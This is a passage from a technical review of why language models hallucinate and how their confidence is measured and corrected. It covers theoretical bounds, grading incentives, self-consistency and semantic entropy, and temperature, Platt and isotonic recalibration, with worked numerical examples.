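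Suppose half of the facts appear once, the model is perfectly calibrated, there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact, and *n* is a million. The bound is then 0.5 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 49%. The paper's explanation of the formula gives the constants as 60 and 6 instead of 300 and 7, but the bound is still about 49% with those values.

The bound is much lower for facts that the training data repeats. Titles of books and articles usually appear in many places, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent titles. Models have nevertheless been notorious for making up references, so these errors must have another cause, such as the network's limited capacity.

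*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the relationship in controlled simulations. Hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen once in training. Miao and Kearns then deliberately made the models less calibrated by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus, which halved the hallucination rate in some cases. The formula's trade-off between calibration and hallucination therefore appears in practice, at least in small models.

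Giving up calibration does not eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that in the same framework any model that ever goes beyond its training data almost certainly hallucinates, calibrated or not. They pick one unseen statement that the model might generate and assume that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. If at most 1,000 of a million unseen statements are true, the chosen one is false with at least 99.9% probability. With the same figures, there is at least a 95% chance that falsehoods make up 98% or more of the model's output on unseen statements. More training data does not change this, although it may leave the model fewer unseen statements to make.

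The weak point is the assumption that all unseen statements look equally plausible to the model. This is reasonable for what someone ate for lunch, but not for most questions people ask, which a model can often answer by reasoning from what it has learned. Das and Srivastava's experiment doesn't settle the matter, because they trained very simple models on only 2,350 customer reviews. They also counted an output as a hallucination if it could not pass for a review, rather than checking whether it was true.

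### From recognising true statements to generating them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to prompts, to models that can say "I don't know", and to all kinds of errors. The journal version, published in *Nature* in April 2026, keeps the main theorem. The idea is that a model that generates only true statements could also be used to recognise them, so it can't be better at generating than at recognising.

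To make this precise, they define a yes-or-no test. Half of its statements are valid ones, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and the other half are errors drawn evenly from all plausible errors. The model takes the test without being asked anything: a statement counts as accepted if the model's probability of generating it is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. If |*V*| is the number of valid statements, then

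$$\text{generation error} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{test error} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at a single threshold. It is the difference between the share of the model's output above that threshold and the share of real text above it. A question about someone's birthday has two valid replies (the date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones, so the middle term is about 0.005. If the test error is 20% and δ is 0.02, the model must generate errors at least 37% of the time.

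Each of the two ways to fail the test produces the factor of 2. First, the model may accept an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model generates an accepted one with a probability above 1/|*E*|, more than twice as much. Second, the model may reject valid statements. Suppose the rejected ones make up 30% of real text, which adds 15 points to the test error. If δ is small, about 30% of the model's own output also falls below the threshold. Valid statements can account for very little of this, because there are few of them and each has a tiny probability, so nearly all of the 30% must be errors, which is about twice the 15 points.

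Pretraining tends to make δ small because its penalty favours calibration. A small δ is only a weak form of calibration, since even a model that gives every possible statement the same probability has a δ of 0.

For arbitrary facts, the theorem's minimum error rate again depends on the share of facts seen once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove the exact bound using the same Good–Turing estimate. It subtracts several terms from that share, including (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* for *N* training examples. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, this term lowers the minimum from 20% to about 8% with a million examples, or to about 18% with 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is barely above the share of facts seen once, so no proof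 could raise the minimum much above that share.

Other errors come from a poor model and disappear with a better one. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, so it can't use an earlier "she" or "he" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of". On an even mix of such sentences, it must be wrong at least half the time. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and got the right answer, 1. Reasoning can't recover a birthday that is missing from the training data.

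### When a guess pays

Post-training can teach a model to say "I don't know", but the usual grading discourages this by scoring that reply zero, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, giving zero for "I don't know", and telling the model about the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns one point, the average score for answering with confidence *p* is then

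$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint gives 2, a misprint.) A model with 80% confidence expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, so it should answer. With 70% confidence it expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. A threshold of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1, and 90% to a penalty of 9.

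The rule works only as well as the model is calibrated. A model that is 90% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time will keep answering under a penalty of 3, and lose 0.6 points per question on average. Each response also shows only whether confidence is above *t*, so it takes several thresholds to measure how well a model judges its chances. But the rule doesn't require the model to state a number, and it tests whether the model acts on its uncertainty.

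Few influential benchmarks grade this way. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, from four popular leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has a language model rate replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help much, but allow 5 or 6 for a fair reply containing hallucinations. The sample is small, but it covers tests that developers cite when they release a model. Some newer benchmarks subtract points for wrong answers.

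The choice of grading method can reverse a ranking. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, without telling the models how they would be graded. The last three columns give the points per 100 questions, calculated from their results.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
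| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 | −209.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 | −46.4 |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When the question included an instruction to make a best guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini could therefore answer about as many questions correctly as o4-mini, but it had guessed less often without the instruction.

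The journal version also tests whether stated penalties would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. Using this method, four models released in 2025, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this lowered every model's score, with Gemini's accuracy falling from 71% to 61%. When the question stated a penalty of 1, the method raised every model's score, Gemini's from 0.46 to 0.55 points per question. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the method, so they would have done better by never answering. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough, which is a sign of overconfidence.

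The proof shows that guessing is the best strategy under right-or-wrong grading, but it can't show how much of the hallucination in current models comes from that incentive, because developers also train and select models for other qualities. Another limit, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that people rarely state a penalty when they ask a question, so a model also has to estimate how serious a mistake would be.

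### Abstaining, looking things up and released models

These results don't make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem still holds for this system because its δ is large. Its output doesn't resemble the text that a base model learns to imitate.

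A model can stop hallucinating without giving up reliable confidence in its answers, because δ concerns how often a model generates statements, not the confidence it attaches to an answer. A system that abstains whenever it lacks the answer can have a large δ and still be right on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. How often a model hallucinates can also vary independently of how well its stated confidence is calibrated. A model that states 0% confidence in every answer has an ECE of 0 if all its answers are wrong, and an ECE of 1 if they are all correct, even though it then never hallucinates.

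*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory of computation to make a stronger claim that hallucination is inevitable. It lists all possible models and defines a "correct" answer for each input so that every model on the list gets at least one wrong. It also uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop running. No program can answer this correctly in every case, so any model that always answers yes or no makes infinitely many mistakes.

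These arguments give no error rate, and the mistakes may all be on questions that nobody asks. They also ignore abstention. A model that is allowed to reply "I don't know" doesn't have to get the halting problem wrong. The paper's proof that every model on the list errs on infinitely many inputs fails as printed, because its formula picks each model only once. A sequence that picks every model infinitely often would fix the proof.

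The statistical bounds are more informative, but they are hard to apply to a released model. Calculating the share of facts seen once requires the training data, which developers of commercial models rarely publish. The bounds also describe the base model, while users get a post-trained model that may search the web. Search can supply a fact that the training data lacks, but right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search fails. The conformal guarantee applies to released models because it assumes nothing about how the model works. However, the operator has to collect labelled questions from the system's actual users, and new ones when the model or the users change.

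## Experiments on single questions: asking for confidence and comparing repeated answers

The two simplest ways to get a confidence estimate from a frozen model are to ask for one and to compare repeated answers. Asking takes little compute, but the stated confidence is often far too high. Comparing repeated answers often separates right answers from wrong ones better, but it takes several times as much compute and fails when the model makes the same mistake every time.

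### Ways of asking

Anthropic introduced P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). A common version of this check on the model's own answer compares the probabilities of the replies "true" and "false":

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p(\text{true})}{p(\text{true}) + p(\text{false})}$$

If the next token is "true" with probability 0.72 and "false" with probability 0.08, P(True) is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.08) = 0.9. In Anthropic's tests, the method worked better when the prompt also included other answers the model had given to the same question.

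Researchers can ask a model to give its confidence as a percentage or on a scale of phrases such as "almost certain", either in the same request as the question or in a follow-up. They can also ask for several candidate answers with a probability for each, then keep the most probable one. This second method is based on a finding from psychology that people become less overconfident if they consider alternatives before they judge.

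### Early success and later overconfidence

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared these prompts on five assistants of the time, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. The questions were 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which test common misconceptions. Stated confidence often had about half the ECE of the models' answer probabilities. Many providers did not release token probabilities, so the paper estimated answer probabilities by sampling ten answers to each question. The result therefore compares stated confidence with agreement among repeated answers.

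| ECE | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, agreement of ten answers | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| ChatGPT, one guess with a probability | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| ChatGPT, four guesses with probabilities | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4, agreement of ten answers | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| GPT-4, one guess with a probability | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| GPT-4, four guesses with probabilities | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

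Asking for a single probability halved the ECE on trivia but made little difference on science questions, where nearly all the improvement came from asking for four guesses. Verbal scales did about as well as numbers. The gains were smaller for some other models, and asking Claude 1 for a single probability raised its ECE on SciQ from 0.216 to 0.265.

The prompts also improved the level of confidence more than its ranking of answers. Tian and colleagues did not report AUROC, but they measured accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage, which depends on the ranking. For GPT-4 on SciQ, this average was 0.820 with agreement between repeated answers and 0.815 with the prompt for four guesses, while the ECE fell by three quarters.

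These gains have not carried over reliably to newer models. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, asked Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, for ten guesses with percentages on TriviaQA. The ECE was 0.341, worse than the 0.240 of P(True). In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), all five models tested were overconfident on questions about tables. GPT-4o stated an average confidence of 99.5% but was right 76% of the time. Its AUROC was 0.522, so its confidence was almost useless for finding the errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also overconfident, but its AUROC was 0.812, so its confidence could be quite useful if the overall level were corrected.

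On unfamiliar tasks, a model's stated confidence may not indicate whether its answer is right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on one unusual task, attributing a text to an author of a certain age. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or tended to be higher on wrong answers. Average confidence differed greatly and consistently between models, so a high number mostly reflected which model had answered.

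Some recent models do much better, at least on multiple-choice questions. On *ConfidenceBench*, two of the 15 models had lower Brier scores than the human tester, and Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that calibration generally improved with model size and reasoning effort, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

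### What post-training and the chat format contribute

Unlike pretrained models, assistants have gone through post-training and receive their input in a chat format, with markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's. Researchers usually test these two differences together, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated them in June 2026. They tested six open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, each in its pretrained version, its post-trained version without the chat format, and its post-trained version with it. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The table gives the ECE averaged over the six models.

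| Source of confidence | Pretrained | Post-trained, no chat format | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Verbal scale | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Post-training caused most of the loss in calibration. The chat format made calibration slightly worse on average, but it lowered the ECE of P(True) for three of the six models.

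The stated confidences look much worse here than in Tian and colleagues' work, partly because the test was different. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each of the four options in turn as the answer and asked for the model's confidence in it, so three of every four answers were wrong. The four confidences should add up to 100%, but when the chat presented the options as the model's own answers, they totaled between 198% and 315% on average, depending on the prompt. These figures measure how readily a model endorses an answer it is given, including answers it would never have chosen.

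Moving the same answer from the assistant's message to the user's message lowered the model's confidence in it. The ECE fell by an average of 0.098 with P(True), 0.179 with percentages and 0.261 with the verbal scale. The effect also appeared on mathematics problems and open-ended questions, and in GPT-5.2, whose ECE fell by 0.077 to 0.113. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would instead have raised confidence when the answer was in the user's message. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a reason to trust it.

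Any chatbot user can apply this result by pasting the answer into a new message and asking how likely it is to be right, which takes one extra call. This reduces overconfidence but doesn't eliminate it, since the four confidences still added up to between 135% and 243%. Part of the effect may come from the wording, because the percentage prompt asked about "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other.

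Calibration also depends on the kind of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example replies. It uses the same logarithmic penalty as pretraining, and this penalty favours calibration. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of preferred replies relative to rejected ones. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, has the model write several answers and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B and found that agreement between repeated answers was still fairly well calibrated after supervised fine-tuning, but adding DPO made its calibration much worse.

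*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found the same pattern after training Qwen3-4B on identical data with each method. Supervised fine-tuning gave well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and GRPO both made calibration worse. However, its DPO test was unusual because the rejected reply for mathematics and trivia was always blank, so the training never contrasted a right answer with a wrong one.

In other experiments, GRPO mainly failed to correct existing overconfidence. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports that GRPO made models about 3% more accurate than supervised fine-tuning did, but left most of their confidences close to 1. GRPO can also make confidence less useful for ranking correct replies above incorrect ones. After GRPO training in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct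 gave its replies higher probabilities, and the gap in probability between correct and incorrect replies shrank.

### From agreement to semantic entropy

Researchers call agreement between repeated answers self-consistency, and often use the most common answer as the final one. The confidence is the share of answers that match the most common one, so with ten answers it moves in steps of ten percentage points. This share doesn't depend on how the other answers are divided.

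Semantic entropy uses all the replies. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute it in three steps:

1. Draw ten answers to the question, with enough randomness for them to differ.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. A language model makes this judgement.
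3. Compute the entropy of the groups, a measure of how spread out the answers are.

If a share *p* of the answers falls in each group, then

$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_{\text{groups}} p \ln p$$

Suppose a model answers ten times when asked for the capital of Australia. Seven replies mean Canberra, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne.

| Meaning | Replies | Share *p* | −*p* ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
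| Canberra | 7 | 0.7 | 0.250 |
| Sydney | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.802 |

The entropy is 0 if all ten replies have the same meaning and 2.30 if they have ten different meanings. If the other three replies had all been Sydney, the agreement would still be 0.7, but the entropy would fall to 0.61.

Grouping by meaning matters because models vary their wording. If the seven Canberra replies were split three, two and two among three wordings, the entropy over exact wordings would be 1.56. The model would look nearly twice as uncertain, although the meaning of its answers had not changed.

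Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models, from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, and five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google searches and simple mathematics. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning and 0.698 for P(True), even with labelled examples in the P(True) prompt. The main version weights the groups by token probabilities, but the version in the table, which only counts replies, did about as well and works with any chatbot. Semantic entropy can rank answers, but it is not a probability, so measuring its ECE requires first converting it to a number between 0 and 1.

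After generating the ten answers, the method still has to group them by comparing each new answer with one member of every existing group, in both directions. This takes 18 short checks if all ten answers agree and up to 90 if they all differ. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) tries to use fewer samples by keeping a probability distribution over the possible meanings and updating it as answers arrive. Developers can also train a model to estimate, in a single reply, how consistent its answers would be.

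The grouping can separate answers that are compatible. Asked when a television service was launched, Llama 2 sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The method put these replies in separate groups and flagged the answer as doubtful. Replies also differ when the question is ambiguous, and low agreement then does not mean that the model lacks knowledge.

### When agreement can be read as a probability

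Nakkiran and colleagues studied when agreement is calibrated by testing models with half a billion to about 70 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after reasoning step by step. Pretrained models that answered directly were well calibrated whether they used a phrase or a sentence. This was true even of models with a billion parameters or fewer, so a model does not have to be accurate to be well calibrated.

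Nakkiran and colleagues propose that a pretrained model is calibrated when it can predict its likely answers from the question alone. To test this, they added a small set of trainable weights to five Qwen2.5 models and, for each style of answering, trained the weights to predict the distribution of each model's final answers to school mathematics problems. Where the added weights predicted the distribution well, the original model also tended to be well calibrated.

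Step-by-step reasoning breaks this condition because the model cannot predict the result before working it out. On school mathematics problems, pretrained models became underconfident when they reasoned. For example, if 60% of the replies give the right answer on almost every problem, agreement is 0.6 but the most common answer is right nearly every time. Post-trained models with reasoning were also underconfident on the school problems but overconfident on harder competition problems, so a correction fitted on one set would worsen calibration on the other.

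Reasoning also makes a model's wrong answers more alike, which is a problem for any method that depends on disagreement. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. They answered each of 1,171 problems from five benchmarks eight times. For each problem, Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers drawn at random would match:

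$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of wrong answers and *n*ₐ is the number of those equal to *a*. If three of four wrong answers are the same, *C* is (3 × 2)/(4 × 3) = 0.5. Reasoning raised *C* in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on competition mathematics and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options. The increase remained when Althoubi compared only problems that the model had got wrong at least twice in both modes.

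Reasoning also made the models right more often. The share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. These effects roughly cancelled out, and majority voting removed about a quarter of the errors on competition mathematics for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting repeated answers by confidence, on eight models and five benchmarks, and none clearly beat a plain majority vote. In the smaller Qwen3 model, answers with a high token probability were more likely to be right when reasoning was off, but less likely when it was on. A confidence score that works in one mode therefore may not work in the other.

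### The same mistake every time

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. It can't detect a misconception that the model learned in training and repeats every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied these repeated errors separately. Althoubi reports that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on errors that varied over fifteen samples, but 0.46 on errors that were the same in all of them. The second figure is below chance because a repeated error has the lowest possible entropy, while some right answers vary a little.

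High agreement can therefore be misleading on hard questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), at least 80% of GPT-4.1's replies agreed in 77% of GPQA cases, and the most common answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1's ECE was 0.41, while a smaller model had lower agreement and a slightly better ECE of 0.36. Some of the agreement came from a preference for certain positions in the list of options. Althoubi reports that shuffling the options cut the majority answer's accuracy from 50% to 29%. The data came from students' course work and lacked the exact model versions, so the 48% is a rough figure.

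Strong models make fewer errors, but voting does not always remove them. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) had models answer questions from the US law school admission test five times each. On one official test of 77 questions, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were right on 97.4%. They repeated the same errors in all five answers, so voting corrected none of them. The paper concludes that more samples would not help. On its larger set of 1,037 questions, however, voting raised GPT-5's accuracy from 97.3% to 99.0%. The paper calls this gain negligible, but voting corrected 18 of about 28 errors.

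A second model can help detect errors that a model repeats every time, because models tend to repeat different errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one mistake every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* trains a classifier on the second model's activations as it reads the first model's answer, which greatly improved detection of these repeated errors. The classifier needs labelled examples and an open-weight second model. Comparing the two models' answers is simpler, but a disagreement does not show which model is wrong.

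Changing the input between answers may also expose errors that repeating the same input would miss. For questions about tables, *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* presented the same table in several formats and measured how often the answers agreed. The ECE was 45% to 63% lower than with stated confidence. For GPT-4o-mini, the ECE fell from 0.300 to 0.165 and the AUROC rose from 0.664 to 0.735.

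### Asking about neighbouring facts

A model that knows a fact usually knows related facts as well. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, use this to test how firmly a model holds an answer. For a question about who was vice-president of a mathematical society, for example, the neighbouring questions might concern other parts of that person's career. The score multiplies the model's accuracy on the main question by the geometric mean of its accuracy on *m* neighbouring ones:

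$$S = p_0 \times (p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_m)^{1/m}$$

If the model always gets the main question right and gets three neighbours right 100%, 80% and 50% of the time, the score is the cube root of 1 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.74. If the model never gets one of the neighbours right, the score is 0.

Xu and colleagues first tested Qwen3-30B on 995 questions that it had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. Misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, cut its accuracy from 100% to 33.8%. They then compared facts with high and low neighbour scores in four open-weight models, again using only questions that the models had always answered correctly. When simulated peers misled Qwen3-30B, its accuracy fell by 17.6% on roughly the third of facts with the highest scores and by 28.8% on those with the lowest. The other models showed similar differences.

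The method needs many calls, roughly 110 per fact (30 answers to the main question and ten to each of about eight neighbouring questions). It also can't yet give a confidence for a new answer, because the neighbouring questions are built around the known right answer. The study reports neither ECE nor AUROC. Since it included only facts the models had right, it does not show whether neighbouring questions would reveal an error that a model repeats every time.

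### Weighing an answer against its alternatives

Models can give high confidence to several answers that cannot all be true. Wang and Stengel-Eskin attribute this to suggestibility: when a model knows little about a subject, merely seeing a claim in the prompt raises its confidence in the claim. It might give 60% to a person's having been born in 1980 and, asked separately, 60% to 1990. Their method, DINCO, has the model write alternatives to its own answer, rate each one separately, and divide the original confidence by the total:

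$$\text{adjusted confidence} = \frac{c_0}{\max\left(1,\; c_0 + \sum_i w_i c_i\right)}$$

Here *c*₀ is the model's confidence in its answer, and the other *c*'s are its confidences in the alternatives. A small separate model estimates the weights *w*, which are lower for alternatives that repeat one another or do not contradict the answer. If the model gives its answer 0.9 and two distinct alternatives 0.6 and 0.5, the total is 2.0 and the adjusted confidence is 0.9/2.0 = 0.45. If it gives the alternatives 0.05 each, the confidence stays at 0.9.

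The model must rate each candidate separately, because if it sees them all together it can choose percentages that add up to 100%, which hides the inconsistency. DINCO then averages the adjusted confidence with the agreement among five repeated answers. Wang and Stengel-Eskin compared DINCO with other methods on SimpleQA's short factual questions.

| Method | Extra work per question | GPT-4.1 ECE | GPT-4.1 AUROC | Gemini 2.5 Flash ECE | Gemini 2.5 Flash AUROC |
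|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 1 rating | 0.547 | 0.644 | 0.409 | 0.617 |
| Ten guesses with percentages | A longer reply | 0.338 | 0.632 | 0.535 | 0.566 |
| Probability of the whole answer | None | 0.263 | 0.800 | 0.098 | 0.773 |
| Agreement | 10 answers | 0.220 | 0.750 | 0.170 | 0.748 |
| DINCO | 5 answers, 5 rated alternatives | 0.089 | 0.786 | 0.088 | 0.762 |
| DINCO, text only | 5 answers, 5 rated alternatives | 0.161 | 0.605 | 0.079 | 0.697 |

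DINCO had a much lower ECE than agreement for both models, but the probability of the whole answer ranked the answers at least as well. That probability costs nothing extra where the provider releases it, although it is useful only when the answer has one standard short form. The text-only version of DINCO also had a low ECE, but it ranked answers worse than plain agreement, so it is a poor choice for deciding which answers to check first.

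On TriviaQA with Qwen3-8B, DINCO had an ECE of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.879, compared with 0.236 and 0.785 for the agreement of ten answers. Agreement still did worse than DINCO with 100 answers. Because DINCO also rates alternative answers, it took about a third more computation than generating ten repeated answers. With DINCO, two randomly chosen answers had different confidences 99.8% of the time, compared with 67% for P(True), which gives users more choice in where to set a threshold. On the smallest model tested, however, the probability of the whole answer had a lower ECE than DINCO.

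### From short questions to harder work

Short factual questions suit these comparisons because graders can check the answers fairly reliably and a program can group them by meaning. These questions also test whether a method can distinguish facts a model knows from guesses. Some methods also work on longer texts that consist of separate facts. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, had a language model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. Semantic entropy detected the false claims better than P(True) did. On biographies by Qwen3-8B, DINCO had a claim-level ECE of 0.076, compared with 0.162 for agreement.

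One claim in a biography can be false while the rest are true, but an early mistake in a calculation or program can make everything after it wrong. Results on separate facts can't show whether a method would detect such a mistake. Sánchez's document questions required models to find and combine information from several files. Across six companies' models, 72% of the wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 80%, and only 9% had one below 50%. OpenAI's model had an average stated confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time.

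Repeating a longer task takes a lot of compute, and the runs may agree on a wrong answer. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), coding agents often produced the same wrong fix across repeated runs, so agreement between the runs would have made the fix look reliable.

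## Experiments that correct the confidence of a frozen model

If a model's confidence is wrong in a regular way, a simple function can correct it without changing the model or its answers. Researchers usually fit this function, called a recalibration, on questions with known answers and apply it to new ones. Without known answers, they can use the pretrained version of the model or the agreement between repeated answers as a guide. Other methods use the model's activations, which can contain information about its accuracy that its stated confidence lacks.

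### Temperature scaling

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested several recalibrations on image and document classifiers. One of the simplest, temperature scaling, was often the most effective. It divides the raw score *z* of each option by the same number, *T*, before turning the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

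Suppose a model gives three answer options the scores 3, 1 and 0.

| Option | Raw score | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 (no change) | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 98% | 84% | 63% |
| B | 1 | 2% | 11% | 23% |
| C | 0 | 0.2% | 4% | 14% |

Researchers choose the *T* that gives the lowest average penalty on questions with known answers, using the same logarithmic penalty as in pretraining. If the model gives these scores on each of 100 questions, and A is right on 63 of them, B on 23 and C on 14, the average penalty is 1.05 at *T* = 1, 0.90 at *T* = 2 and 0.93 at *T* = 3, so the best temperature is 2.

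Option A stays first at every temperature, so the model's accuracy doesn't change. However, if there are more than two options, the ranking of questions by confidence can change. Suppose the scores on another question are 1.6, 0 and −10. Its top option has 83% at *T* = 1, just below the first question's 84%, but 69% at *T* = 2, above the first question's 63%. Temperature scaling can therefore change AUROC a little. With two options, AUROC stays the same because the scaled confidence always increases with the original confidence.

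### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

With two options, such as "true" and "false", temperature scaling can't move a confidence from above 50% to below it. Platt scaling can, because it also adds a constant:

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(az+b)}}$$

Here *z* is a raw score and *q* is the corrected confidence. The numbers *a* and *b* come from labelled examples, with the same penalty as before. Platt scaling also works on a stated confidence *c* if *z* is its log-odds, ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)). With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −1.5, for example, a stated 90% becomes 40% and a stated 60% becomes 21%. A stated 100% has infinite log-odds, so users have to lower it slightly first, for example to 99%. Researchers have also applied Platt scaling to coding agents' estimates of their own success.

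Platt scaling assumes a curve of a particular shape. Isotonic regression assumes only that the corrected confidence should never fall as the raw confidence rises. Among all functions *f* that meet this condition, it picks the one that minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(f(c_i) - y_i\bigr)^2$$

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In practice, a program sorts the answers by confidence and averages neighbours that are in the wrong order. Suppose five answers have confidences of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and only the first and third are wrong. The verdicts are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The second and third are in the wrong order, so both become 0.5, and the corrected confidences are 0%, 50%, 50%, 100% and 100%. Confidences of exactly 0% and 100% are obviously too extreme for five examples, so the method needs more data than this.

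Isotonic regression has a theoretical advantage over Platt scaling. Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026) prove in *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* that its expected calibration error on new answers shrinks towards zero as the number of labelled answers grows. This holds for any model and any questions, as long as the labelled and new answers are independent draws from the same source. The proof relies on averaging. A thousand labelled answers can produce at most about 90 distinct corrected values, so most of these values are averages over several answers. Platt scaling can have no such guarantee, because it gives each distinct raw score a different corrected value.

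The guarantee is weak at realistic sample sizes. The bound shrinks roughly as *n* to the power −1/6, where *n* is the number of labels, so halving it takes at least 64 times as many labels.

### How many labels, and what happens when the questions change

These methods don't require a fixed number of labelled examples, but a rough calculation shows how much error to expect. If a model is right 70% of the time, its accuracy measured on 50 questions has a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. This falls to 3.2 points with 200 questions and 1.4 with 1,000. A temperature or Platt correction uses all the examples to fit one or two numbers, so its error in the overall level of confidence should be about this large. Isotonic regression divides the examples among several levels. If it divides 200 examples equally among ten levels, the measured accuracy at each level has a standard deviation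 of about 10 points.

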